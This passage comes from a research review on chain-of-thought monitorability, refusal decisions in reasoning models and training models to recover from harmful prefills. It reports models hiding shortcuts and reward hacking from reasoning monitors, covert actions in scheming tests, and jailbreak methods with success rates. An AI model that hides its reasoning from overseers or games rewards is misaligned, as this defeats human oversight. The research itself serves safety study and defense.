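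In the first test, Qwen3-8B solved puzzles in a computer terminal and submitted its answers to a checking program. The researchers had changed the correct answers at random, so the model could succeed reliably only by reading them from the program's code. One version of the test penalized the word "verifier" in the output, and another used a language model to judge whether the output mentioned reading the code.

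In the second, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model factored the derivatives of polynomials, with a penalty for writing out the expanded derivative in the answer. In the third, Qwen3-4B answered questions that had random correct answers but came with a hint, such as a remark that a professor had given the answer. The penalty applied if the output mentioned the hint.

| Test | Ordinary training: reward | Ordinary training: detection | Both remedies: reward | Both remedies: detection |
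|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal, word penalty | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | about 0.85 |
| Terminal, model as judge | 0.45 | 0.06 | about 0.53 | about 0.21 |
| Factoring derivatives | high | near 0 | about 1.0 | about 0.26 |
| Questions with hints | high | much lower than without a penalty | close to 0 | similar to training without a penalty |

In the terminal test, the combined remedies kept the reasoning readable without reducing reward. The result was less dramatic in the judged version than in the word version, since the detection rate was only 0.17 even without a penalty. On the factoring task, the remedies restored most of the expanded derivatives that had disappeared from the reasoning.

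The factoring result is weaker evidence of misleading reasoning than the other two. The prompt included examples that used the product rule, which avoids the expansion. The model didn't use that method before training, but it may have learned to. The expansion would then have disappeared because the model no longer needed it.

The remedies failed on the questions with hints. Used together, they kept the hint in the reasoning about as often as training without a penalty did, but the training reward fell almost to zero. Each remedy alone kept more of the reward but protected the reasoning less. The training reward combines task success and the penalty, so a value near zero doesn't show whether the models stopped using the hint or kept mentioning it in their answers.

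An earlier terminal experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model reported task success separately. When the judge was a language model, the penalty lowered the pass rate by 11 percentage points on average, to 82.6% after 10,000 episodes. In a single run of 40,000 episodes, the pass rate reached 87% while the judge's score for mentions in the reasoning fell to 0.05. So the lower pass rate may be partly due to short training, and longer training may make spillover worse.

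These models were small and could succeed without writing down the missing text. Drori and colleagues point out that their results don't contradict earlier work in which reasoning stayed readable when the model needed it to complete the task. Spillover should matter most for facts the model can use without writing them down, such as a hint or the location of an answer. Unfortunately, a model's reason for taking a forbidden shortcut may often be such a fact.

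### Rewards that disagree with the prompt

Reasoning can also become uninformative even when training doesn't penalize the model for openly admitting what it is doing. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open-weight models with rewards that contradicted the task. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the model was rewarded for exceeding it. In another, the model compared answers that people had rated equally good and received a higher reward for favoring those from Google's Gemini. In the third, the model wrote code and was rewarded only if the code passed some tests and failed others.

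The reward depended only on the answer, but the gradient covered both the reasoning and the answer, with the same advantage for every token. By the end of training, the models produced the wrongly rewarded behavior in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of these cases. On the length task, the reasoning was mostly about how to stay within the limit, but the answer that followed was up to three times too long.

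This differs somewhat from the effect that Drori and colleagues found. On the length task, the reasoning kept discussing the instruction while the answer stopped following it. The reasoning could still contribute to the behavior. When Yan and Hewitt had an untrained model write the answer from some of this reasoning, reasoning that listed many topics to cover led to overlong answers about as often as reasoning that openly stated the wrong goal. A reward on the answer can therefore favor reasoning that produces a behavior without favoring reasoning that explains it. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) makes a similar theoretical argument about motivated reasoning.

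Yan and Hewitt's remedy trains the model to state in its reasoning what the reward favors. A language model examines responses and their scores from a first training run and writes a description of the reward. A second run adds this description to the prompt for half of the samples, then trains the model to produce the resulting text without the description in the prompt. The share of cases the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85%. On the comparison task, however, the monitor also raised more false alarms about models trained on the correct reward.

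*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a training stage that increases the mutual information between the reasoning and the answer, meaning how much one reveals about the other. In three models whose reasoning had become less informative, this restored most or all of the performance a monitor had lost. Both methods deliberately train the reasoning, whereas reward targeting tries to shield it from one source of training pressure.

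### A penalty on the reasoning itself

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the more direct case, a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and not part of any production model.

During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone reading only the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

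The 61% drop is in vocabulary, and the number of openly discussed shortcuts didn't necessarily fall by as much. If the 26% increase reflects the total number of shortcuts, the number the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, while the number it took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled. Most shortcuts were still visible at the end, but the reasoning had become a much worse guide to how many there were.

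Google also examined a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the grader. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the direct penalty caused the drop. If that run still penalized shortcuts in the answers, any spillover into the reasoning was too weak to notice. Drori and colleagues found spillover in every setting they tried, but they chose to penalize things the reasoning had to mention, so ordinary training may cause less of it.

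Other companies have made similar mistakes without finding clear damage. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well monitors could use that reasoning, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

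A grader may see the reasoning and mostly ignore it, so exposure alone is weak evidence of how strong the pressure is. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer considers OpenAI's evidence moderately strong. But training could have removed a rare kind of statement, such as a mention of a misaligned goal, without changing an average score. The review also suggests that spillover from answers could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

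### What masking a reward controls

If a developer masks a penalty on some tokens, those tokens don't contribute directly to its gradient. The model's behavior on them can still change, because the penalty on the other tokens updates parameters that the model uses to generate all of them. Similarly, penalizing one sentence of an ordinary response can change how the model writes the others.

Using separate models removes this connection, but it requires running two models and, in the hint test, gives up some of the reward. A KL penalty on the reasoning tokens might be a less demanding compromise. It would limit changes in the reasoning whatever caused them, much as Qi and colleagues' constrained loss limited changes to the first five tokens of a response during fine-tuning. But it would also limit useful changes, and a model that starts out with uninformative reasoning would tend to keep it.

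## Where reasoning models decide to refuse

When a model answers without reasoning first, its first few words usually determine whether it refuses. A reasoning model may write hundreds of words before its answer, so it could decide later and for better reasons. Safety training would then be able to act at many more points in the response.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method meant to make a reasoning model apply safety rules as it reasons about a request. The developers first train the model to be helpful, without any safety data. They then put the relevant safety rules in the prompt, have the model reason about a request and answer it, and delete the rules from the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning on the resulting text teaches the model to recall and apply the rules when they are not in the prompt. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning with a reward model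 that is given the rules.

In OpenAI's example, a user writes in a simple cipher to ask for a payment method that the police can't trace. The model, o1, decodes the message, notes that the user is trying to trick it, goes through the rules and refuses. A model that had to begin its answer immediately couldn't write out these steps first. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. But the two models differ in many ways besides reasoning about rules, so the comparison doesn't show how much that reasoning contributed.

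OpenAI later used the method with rules against scheming. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, the rate of covert actions in its tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly because they recognized the tests.

The results are weaker when a small model learns from a larger one's reasoning. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models on the safety reasoning of seven others. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers. On those answers, their predictions were closer to those they made before this training than they were on safe answers. The students were also inconsistent. For many of the requests on which a student failed once, more than half of eight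 samples were safe.

### What the first thinking token predicts

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested whether open-weight models use their reasoning to decide whether to refuse. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B received 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless prompts, many of which look suspicious. A final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four safety classifiers agreed that it was one.

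The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the model's final decision from its internal state at the first token of the reasoning. They measured the probe's success by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen refusal a higher score than a randomly chosen compliant answer. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and scoring every refusal above every compliant answer would give 1.

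The probes scored 0.84 to 0.95. They classified up to 88% correctly when refusals and compliant answers were weighted equally. A second probe that saw only the text of the first token did little better than chance. The signal rose sharply at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and was weak for most of the prompt before that.

An early signal is unsurprising, because even a model that answers without reasoning must have something close to a decision at the end of the prompt, when its next token may be the "I" that starts a refusal or the "Sure" that starts a compliant answer. The more important question is whether the reasoning can still change the outcome.

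### How much remains open after the first fifth

To measure this, Ri and colleagues sampled eight chains of thought per prompt and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From each cut they sampled eight final answers. If a share $q$ of these are refusals, the continuation variance for that prefix is

$$4q(1-q),$$

which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The table shows four invented prefixes.

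| Prefix | Refusals out of 8 | Continuation variance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 0.44 |
| D | 4 | 1 |

The average here is 0.36, compared with an expected 0.875 if each of the eight answers were a coin flip. All four models were already below 0.2 at the 20% cut and fell further after that. Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the reasoning, and that the rest mostly continues what that first fifth started.

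The measure has two limitations. It would score prefixes A and B at zero even if they came from the same prompt, in which case the reasoning before the cut would have decided everything. Pathmanathan and Huang's results suggest that this can happen, since their students often gave both safe and unsafe answers to the same request. Also, a fifth of a 1,000-token chain is 200 tokens, much deeper than the opening of an ordinary refusal.

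Continuation variance also compares only answers from the same cut. The model seems to have answered directly from each cut, without resuming its reasoning. If so, it could always refuse after 20% of a chain and always comply after the full chain, and continuation variance would be zero at both points.

A model that nearly always complies can also beat a coin-flip baseline easily. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts and refused only 6.0% of the harmless ones. If it had refused at random at those rates, regardless of its reasoning, its continuation variance would have been about 0.29. The same calculation gives about 0.78 for GPT-OSS-20B, so a value below 0.2 is much stronger evidence in that model's case.

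### Turning the thinking off

Comparing answers with and without thinking is a more direct test. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers per prompt in each mode and checked whether the majority decision changed. It stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the kind of prompt.

When thinking did change the decision, it mostly changed how willing the model was to answer any prompt, harmful or harmless. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3 and Phi-4 tended to comply more with both kinds, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. No model got better at both refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. Forcing the models to think past the point where they would normally stop changed little.

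The direction of the change in GPT-OSS-20B fits the earlier prefill results for the larger GPT-OSS-120B, which lost nearly all its resistance when it skipped its reasoning. A change in up to 30% of decisions is not negligible. But thinking didn't reliably help these models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

Ri and colleagues then looked at passages that read like deliberation. Three language models labeled each sentence of the reasoning as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning chains switched from one leaning to the other at least once. For each switch, the researchers sampled 100 answers from just before it and 100 from just after.

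About 74% of the changes came when the outcome was already settled, meaning at least 95% of the answers from that point agreed. Between 71% and 92% had no statistically significant effect on the answer. The changes that did have an effect moved the answer in the direction the text suggested in 87% to 98% of cases. Reasoning that changes the decision is therefore rare in these models, but it does occur.

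### Does an early signal mean an early decision?

If a request is plainly harmful or plainly harmless, the model has nothing to deliberate about, so its decision should be predictable from the start. Ri and colleagues avoided the easiest benchmarks, on which some of their models refuse nearly everything. But a prompt that gets past safety training isn't necessarily a hard decision for the model. Qwen3-8B complied with 91.2% of the prompts in one harmful set, perhaps because a well-disguised request looks harmless to it. A better test would use prompts that the model refuses about half the time with thinking turned off, since thinking could help most on those.

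A probe also can't show that the information it finds causes the decision. The state at the first token might record that a request mentions explosives, which would predict a refusal even if the model decided only later, after reasoning about the explosives. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the written reasoning of one 8-billion-parameter model changed many of its decisions, so its refusals depend partly on that reasoning.

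In some models, the tendency to refuse seems to disappear at the end of their reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to detect refusal and applied it throughout the chain of thought. In several poorly aligned models, the refusal score stayed high through most of the thinking and then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Phi-4 and Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop. Cutting the thinking short made the poorly aligned models refuse more often. Disabling about 3% of the attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, reduced the attack success rate to below 10%.

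This looks like a late decision, but it doesn't contradict the early signal. Yin and colleagues trained their probe on refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones, so the probe may partly detect harmful requests. Ri and colleagues trained theirs on the final decision. If the late drop happens reliably for certain prompts, the outcome is predictable from the first token even though it depends on what happens at the last token.

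Ri and colleagues' main tests also only cover models with up to 20 billion parameters. They found a similar early signal in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model but don't report the on-off comparison for it. The strongest current models could use their reasoning quite differently, and outside researchers can't read those models' internal states to check.

### Too little reasoning about safety

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, offer a more hopeful explanation, that models reason too little about safety when a request is complicated. They tested Qwen3-1.7B on jailbreaks at three levels of complexity and measured how much of its reasoning was about safety.

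| Complexity | Average thinking tokens | Safety share, refusals | Safety share, successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 371 | 55.1% | 27.2% | 9% |
| Medium | 712 | 41.9% | 18.7% | 36% |
| High | 1,096 | 24.8% | 6.4% | 58% |

The shares fall partly because the reasoning gets longer. If refusals and failures were both of average length, the refusals would have contained roughly 200, 300 and 270 tokens about safety, and the failures 100, 130 and 70. On that estimate, the amount of safety reasoning in refusals didn't shrink with complexity. The correlation could also arise because a model that is going to refuse will naturally write about why.

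Wei and colleagues support their interpretation with a theorem that treats a prompt as an average of one harmful concept and $k$ harmless ones, so the harmful concept makes up $1/(k+1)$ of the whole. Under their assumptions, the number of safety judgments needed for a refusal grows at least in proportion to $k$. This account is plausible, but it comes from a highly simplified model of how reasoning affects the answer.

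The RAPO training method first teaches a model to open its reasoning with a paragraph of safety analysis. It then applies GRPO with two scores. The analysis gets 1 if its depth suits the request, 0 if it is superficial or excessive, and −1 if it is missing or incoherent. The final answer gets 1 or −1. Because RAPO rewards the reasoning text directly, it risks teaching the model to write analysis that merely satisfies the judge.

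For Qwen3-8B, RAPO lowered the attack success rate on the WildJailbreak benchmark from 62.3% to 7.4%. The share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered also fell, from 99.2% to 90.4%. In an ablation with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the supervised stage lowered the attack success rate from 70.9% to 36.1%. Adding a reward for the final answer alone lowered it to 22.3%, and also rewarding the depth of the analysis lowered it to 15.8%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require the reward for analysis.

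Ri and colleagues retested RAPO on their own prompts and got much worse results.

| Model | Harmful compliance, before | After RAPO | Over-refusal, before | After RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 34.7% | 6.0% | 35.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 17.7% | 21.2% | 49.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 55.4% | 38.5% | 53.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |

In both papers, RAPO reduces Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance and increases its over-refusal, but the size of the increase in over-refusal differs. Differences in the harmless prompts probably explain much of this. Qwen3-8B refused only about 1% of the XSTest prompts before training, whereas Ri and colleagues chose prompts that tend to provoke mistaken refusals. The papers also used different judges. The results for Phi-4 and GPT-OSS are harder to interpret because Ri and colleagues had to adapt the method to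 those models' formats. None of the nine defenses they tested, including RAPO, improved both measures on any of the four models.

### When reasoning weakens refusals

Some evidence suggests that reasoning can make a model less safe. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, compared refusal rates with reasoning on and off for 520 harmful requests. They sent the requests as written and with three known jailbreaks: FlipAttack and ArtPrompt, which disguise the text, and PAP, which uses persuasion.

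| Jailbreak | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | GLM-4.6, off | GLM-4.6, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.7% |
| FlipAttack | 92.3% | 57.4% | 95.2% | 70.6% |
| PAP | 85.6% | 73.1% | 90.4% | 84.0% |
| ArtPrompt | 46.4% | 40.0% | 58.1% | 39.6% |

Part of the drop may come from greater ability, because a model has to work out a disguised request before it can comply, and reasoning helps with that. The test also included no harmless requests, so the drop could be the same general shift toward compliance that Ri and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B. The paper's evidence that the damage grows with the length of reasoning comes mostly from a different measure: how much accuracy models lose on math and logic problems when the prompt contains distracting text.

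Earlier work found no such harm from longer reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) varied the reasoning budget of 12 open models from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The refusal rate for harmful requests hardly changed, staying around 70% for Qwen3-8B. Resistance to prompt injection, in which text placed in a document is meant to give the model new instructions, generally improved, rising from about 35% to 75% for QwQ-32B.

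The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Without a jailbreak, reasoning made almost no difference to refusals in either study. The losses appeared under jailbreaks, while the gains came in a task where the prompt explicitly told the model to ignore other instructions. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division in OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. More reasoning made attacks less successful when the rule was unambiguous, but attackers could still word harmful requests so that it was unclear whether answering would break the rules. Reasoning seems to help most when the model has a clear rule to check against. The model's initial robustness may also matter, since *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust.

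Wu, Xiong and colleagues attribute the losses to what they call attention dilution. At each step, a model divides a fixed amount of attention among all earlier tokens. If every token got an equal share, a 100-token prompt would receive all of it before the reasoning starts but only 10% after 900 tokens of reasoning. They found that attention to the prompt falls as the reasoning gets longer. It is less clear why this would make a model comply, because the prompts here seem to contain only the harmful request and the jailbreak, not safety rules that the model could stop attending to.

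The proposed remedy is to repeat the prompt after the reasoning, just before the model answers. For Qwen3-8B, this raised the average refusal rate under the three jailbreaks from 56.8% to 61.8%. The average without reasoning was 74.7%, so repeating the prompt recovered a little over a quarter of the loss. Dilution may therefore explain part of the loss, but probably not most of it.

A fixed reminder to check whether the answer is safe worked slightly better, at 63.6%. But on competition math problems with distracting text, repeating the prompt raised accuracy from 25.0% to 28.3%, while the reminder lowered it slightly. Repeating the prompt therefore seems to help the model use the prompt in general, while the reminder mainly encourages refusal. Without a test on harmless requests, we can't tell how much either would increase over-refusal.

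## Training a model to recover in the middle of a response

Standard training gives a model almost no practice in stopping a harmful answer it has already begun, because harmful beginnings are rare both in human-written examples and in the model's own samples. The direct remedy is to include such beginnings in training and teach the model what to write next. Methods differ mainly in where the beginnings come from and how far into a response they extend.

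### Refusals after a harmful beginning

Qi and colleagues built each of their 256 recovery examples from a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model receives the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to write the refusal from there. In one example, the answer starts with a step of bomb-making instructions and breaks off into "I cannot fulfill your request". The full loss is

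$$-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

The second term protects the model's usefulness by training it on harmless instructions $x'$ paired with the original model's responses $y'$. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2. The harmful tokens in $h_{\le k}$ serve only as context and get a credit of 0, so the loss never directly trains the model to write them.

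Half the time $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise, $k$ is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. Each nonzero depth therefore comes up 0.5% of the time, or about once per pass through the 256 examples. With so few examples at each depth, the method works only if the model generalizes across depths.

The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after this training.

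| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix (GCG), HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized suffix (GCG), AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

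The cost was small. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

GCG, which searches for a string of text to add to the request, still succeeded against the trained model almost one time in five. This may be because the added text stays in the context for the whole response and can make the model less likely to refuse later on, whereas a prefill supplies only the beginning of the response. The trained model also lost less safety when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo its alignment.

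The prefill tests went no deeper than 40 tokens, well within the trained range of 100. They don't show what happens beyond it.

### How far a recovery penalty reaches

Young proposes a change to the training objective that would reward recovery at every position. Let $R$ be a set of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", and let $Q$ be a distribution of harmful prefixes that an attacker might use. The new term penalizes the model whenever it fails to start recovering:

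$$\mu \sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\, \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim Q}\big[1 - \pi_\theta(R \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

The constant $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\gamma$, which is at most 1, makes it weaker at later positions.

Past the harm horizon, only this penalty and the KL penalty matter. Suppose the base model gives the recovery tokens a total probability of $p_0$ after some prefix, and the trained model gives them $p$. With $\beta = \mu\gamma^{t-1}$, the best $p$ minimizes $\beta(1-p)$ plus the KL divergence. Setting the derivative to zero gives

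$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \beta.$$

The penalty therefore adds $\beta$ to the log-odds of recovery, which multiplies the odds by $e^\beta$. If $p_0$ is 0.001 and $\beta$ is 5, the odds grow by a factor of 148 and the probability rises to about 13%. The effect fades as follows when $\mu = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Position | $\beta$ | Probability of a recovery token |
|---|---|---|
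| 1 | 5.00 | 12.9% |
| 50 | 3.06 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 1.85 | 0.63% |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.103% |

If a probability of 13% per token held for 20 tokens in a row, the model would produce at least one recovery token 94% of the time. At position 500, the same calculation gives 2%, almost exactly the base model's rate without any penalty. Doubling $\mu$ at this $\gamma$ moves any given level of protection only about 69 tokens deeper.

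Setting $\gamma$ to 1 would protect all positions equally, but the model would have to diverge further from the base model. Moving $p$ from 0.1% to 13% takes a KL divergence of about 0.51 at each position, or about 250 over 500 positions. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the total is only about 10. Young concludes that uniform depth requires unlimited divergence from the base model. This is true only if responses can be arbitrarily long, but even for 500 positions, 250 would be a large divergence.

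This calculation probably overstates how much recovery would add to the KL term. In Young's objective, the penalty averages over the attacker's prefixes, while the KL term averages over the model's own responses. The formula for $\beta$ is exact only if a prefix is equally common in both. If the model almost never writes a certain harmful beginning, its behavior after that beginning hardly affects the KL term, and the optimal shift toward recovery would be much larger. A more serious problem is likely to be that harmless responses could change, because they use the same parameters.

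Young presents the penalty as a theoretical basis for recovery examples and reports no experiments with it. Training with the penalty might be slow because its gradient, like that of a harm-based reward, is tiny when recovery is rare. In this example, the gradient would be about 0.001, compared with 0.999 for a recovery example. Qi and colleagues' loss also varies differently with depth, since it treats positions up to 100 equally and ignores the rest.

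### Training on the worst insertion

Lyu and colleagues place harmful text inside a refusal instead of at the start of the response. For each training example, their method cuts a written refusal at 32 random points and adds the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer after each cut. It then picks the version where the current model is most likely to fail to recover, and trains the model to give the refusal after the harmful text.

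To compare the 32 versions, it calculates

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{T}\log \pi_\theta(\text{harmful continuation}) - \max_{j}\frac{1}{|r_j|}\log \pi_\theta(r_j),$$

where $T$ is the length of the harmful continuation and $r_1$ to $r_4$ are four short refusals. The score is high if the model finds the harmful text easy to continue and every one of the refusals hard to start.

The table compares this training with training on recovery examples that always put the harmful text first. Both methods used exactly 50 harmful tokens in training. The figures are attack success rates when the test used 50 or 100 harmful tokens.

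| Model | Position of harmful text in training | Insertion, 50 | Insertion, 100 | Prefill, 50 | Prefill, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Start | 22.3% | 34.3% | 9.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Worst insertion | 3.4% | 5.9% | 11.0% | 21.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Start | 23.7% | 35.3% | 4.2% | 29.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Worst insertion | 2.5% | 10.4% | 4.2% | 23.1% |
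| Gemma-2-9B | Start | 17.0% | 24.8% | 13.5% | 22.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Worst insertion | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.1% | 29.2% |

The benefits of training in the middle of a response carried over to the start more than the benefits of training at the start carried over to the middle. The insertion method resisted prefills about as well as the method designed for them on the two Llama models, and somewhat worse on Gemma.

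Protection also weakened when prefills were longer than those used in training. For Llama-3.1 with start-of-response training, attack success rose from 4.2% at 50 tokens to 20.6% at 75 and 29.0% at 100. Some of the model's ability to recover carries over to longer harmful passages, but far from all of it. Lyu and colleagues suggest varying the length during training, as Qi and colleagues did, which might reduce the loss of protection.

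On 200 requests from another benchmark, insertion training also lowered GCG's success rate against Llama-2 from 34.5% to 2.5%. The baseline was the original model, so some of the improvement may come from additional safety training of any kind. It is also unclear from these results whether choosing the worst of 32 insertions matters, because the comparison doesn't include a version that picks one at random.

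### Strengthening changes that alignment already made

Bach and colleagues try to find where safety training remained incomplete. At each position in 330 harmful answers, their method selects the 100 tokens that the base model favors most relative to the aligned model. It then penalizes the trained model's squared logits for those tokens. Unlike the methods above, the method needs no written refusals.

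To preserve other abilities, the model also learns to imitate a teacher on grade-school math problems. The teacher's logits are 1.2 times those of the aligned model minus 0.2 times those of the base model, which slightly exaggerates what alignment changed.

| Model | Prefill success before | Prefill success after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
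| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Scores on general knowledge and common-sense tests hardly changed. But the results varied a lot between models, and Qwen-2.5 still complied almost half the time.

Bach and colleagues also trained Llama-2 on Qi and colleagues' recovery examples, which reduced the success rate of prefill attacks to 0.8%. If they used 384 prompts, as they did for Qwen-3, the difference between 0.8% and 0.5% is a single answer. The two methods were also close against GCG attacks, at 1.6% and 0.4%. Recovery examples therefore did about as well without a search for undertrained tokens.

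The good results also don't confirm the diagnosis behind the method. Most of the selected tokens are punctuation, formatting and common words, which, as discussed in an earlier section, don't reliably indicate incomplete training. The penalty is also imprecise, because it pulls logits toward zero and so raises any that are negative.

Before the training in the Qwen-3 test, 145 of the model's 384 responses included explicit reasoning about safety, but 136 of those were still harmful, typically because the reasoning came after the harmful content. After the training, 231 responses included such reasoning, and 196 of those were safe.

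### Starting from the model's own unsafe reasoning

Fixed examples of harmful text may not resemble the mistakes a model makes, and those mistakes change during training. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects unsafe reasoning from the model as it trains.

A separate guard model labels every token of the chain of thought as safe or unsafe. If two unsafe labels occur in a row, the method cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe token and stores the text up to that point. Later, the model continues each stored beginning 16 times. A continuation earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is safe and, for a harmless request, is not a refusal. The method keeps only the 256 most recent beginnings, so they reflect the model's current mistakes.

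The table compares this method with ordinary DAPO, which uses the same reward and the same 3,000 prompts but starts every response from the prompt alone, and with RECAP, an earlier method that starts half of its responses from fixed flawed reasoning. In some tests, researchers placed either 50 tokens of unsafe reasoning or a complete unsafe chain of thought in the response and measured how often the final answer was still safe.

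| Model | Training | Safe on WildJailbreak | Safe after 50 unsafe tokens | Safe after full unsafe reasoning | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 48.1% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 91.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DAPO | 70.5% | 31.3% | 11.5% | 95.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | RECAP | 74.9% | 38.9% | 14.5% | 94.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Self-ReSET | 91.3% | 74.8% | 39.7% | 96.4% |
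| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 48.8% | 17.9% | 13.0% | 96.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DAPO | 87.8% | 52.8% | 22.0% | 91.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | RECAP | 93.0% | 72.4% | 40.7% | 94.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Self-ReSET | 94.6% | 82.1% | 63.4% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 56.0% | 7.5% | 2.8% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | DAPO | 82.8% | 56.6% | 40.6% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | RECAP | 80.2% | 60.4% | 40.6% | 96.2% |
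| Qwen3-8B | Self-ReSET | 95.1% | 87.7% | 81.1% | 96.4% |

The comparison with DAPO is good evidence that starting points matter. With the same reward, practice starting from unsafe reasoning roughly doubled Qwen3-8B's recovery rate after a full unsafe chain of thought. Accuracy on competition math stayed about the same or improved slightly.

Cutting the reasoning early probably matters. Before training, Qwen3-8B recovered 7.5% of the time after 50 unsafe tokens. If every stored beginning had that chance of recovery, 71% of groups of 16 would contain at least one success to learn from. After a full unsafe chain of thought, the model recovered 2.8% of the time, which would lower that share to 37%.

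The evidence that a model learns more from its own errors than from copied ones is weaker. Self-ReSET beat RECAP throughout the table, but the two methods differ in several ways. Zhang and colleagues used their own reproduction of RECAP, in which every fixed beginning was 500 tokens long, while Self-ReSET cuts at the first unsafe token. RECAP also uses flawed reasoning that leans toward refusing harmless requests.

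R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote the fixed harmful beginnings before training. RECAP was therefore training that model on its own old mistakes, and Self-ReSET still did much better. Self-ReSET's advantage on that model must come from more recent mistakes, earlier cuts or some other difference in training. A cleaner test would train on another model's errors, cut by the same rule.

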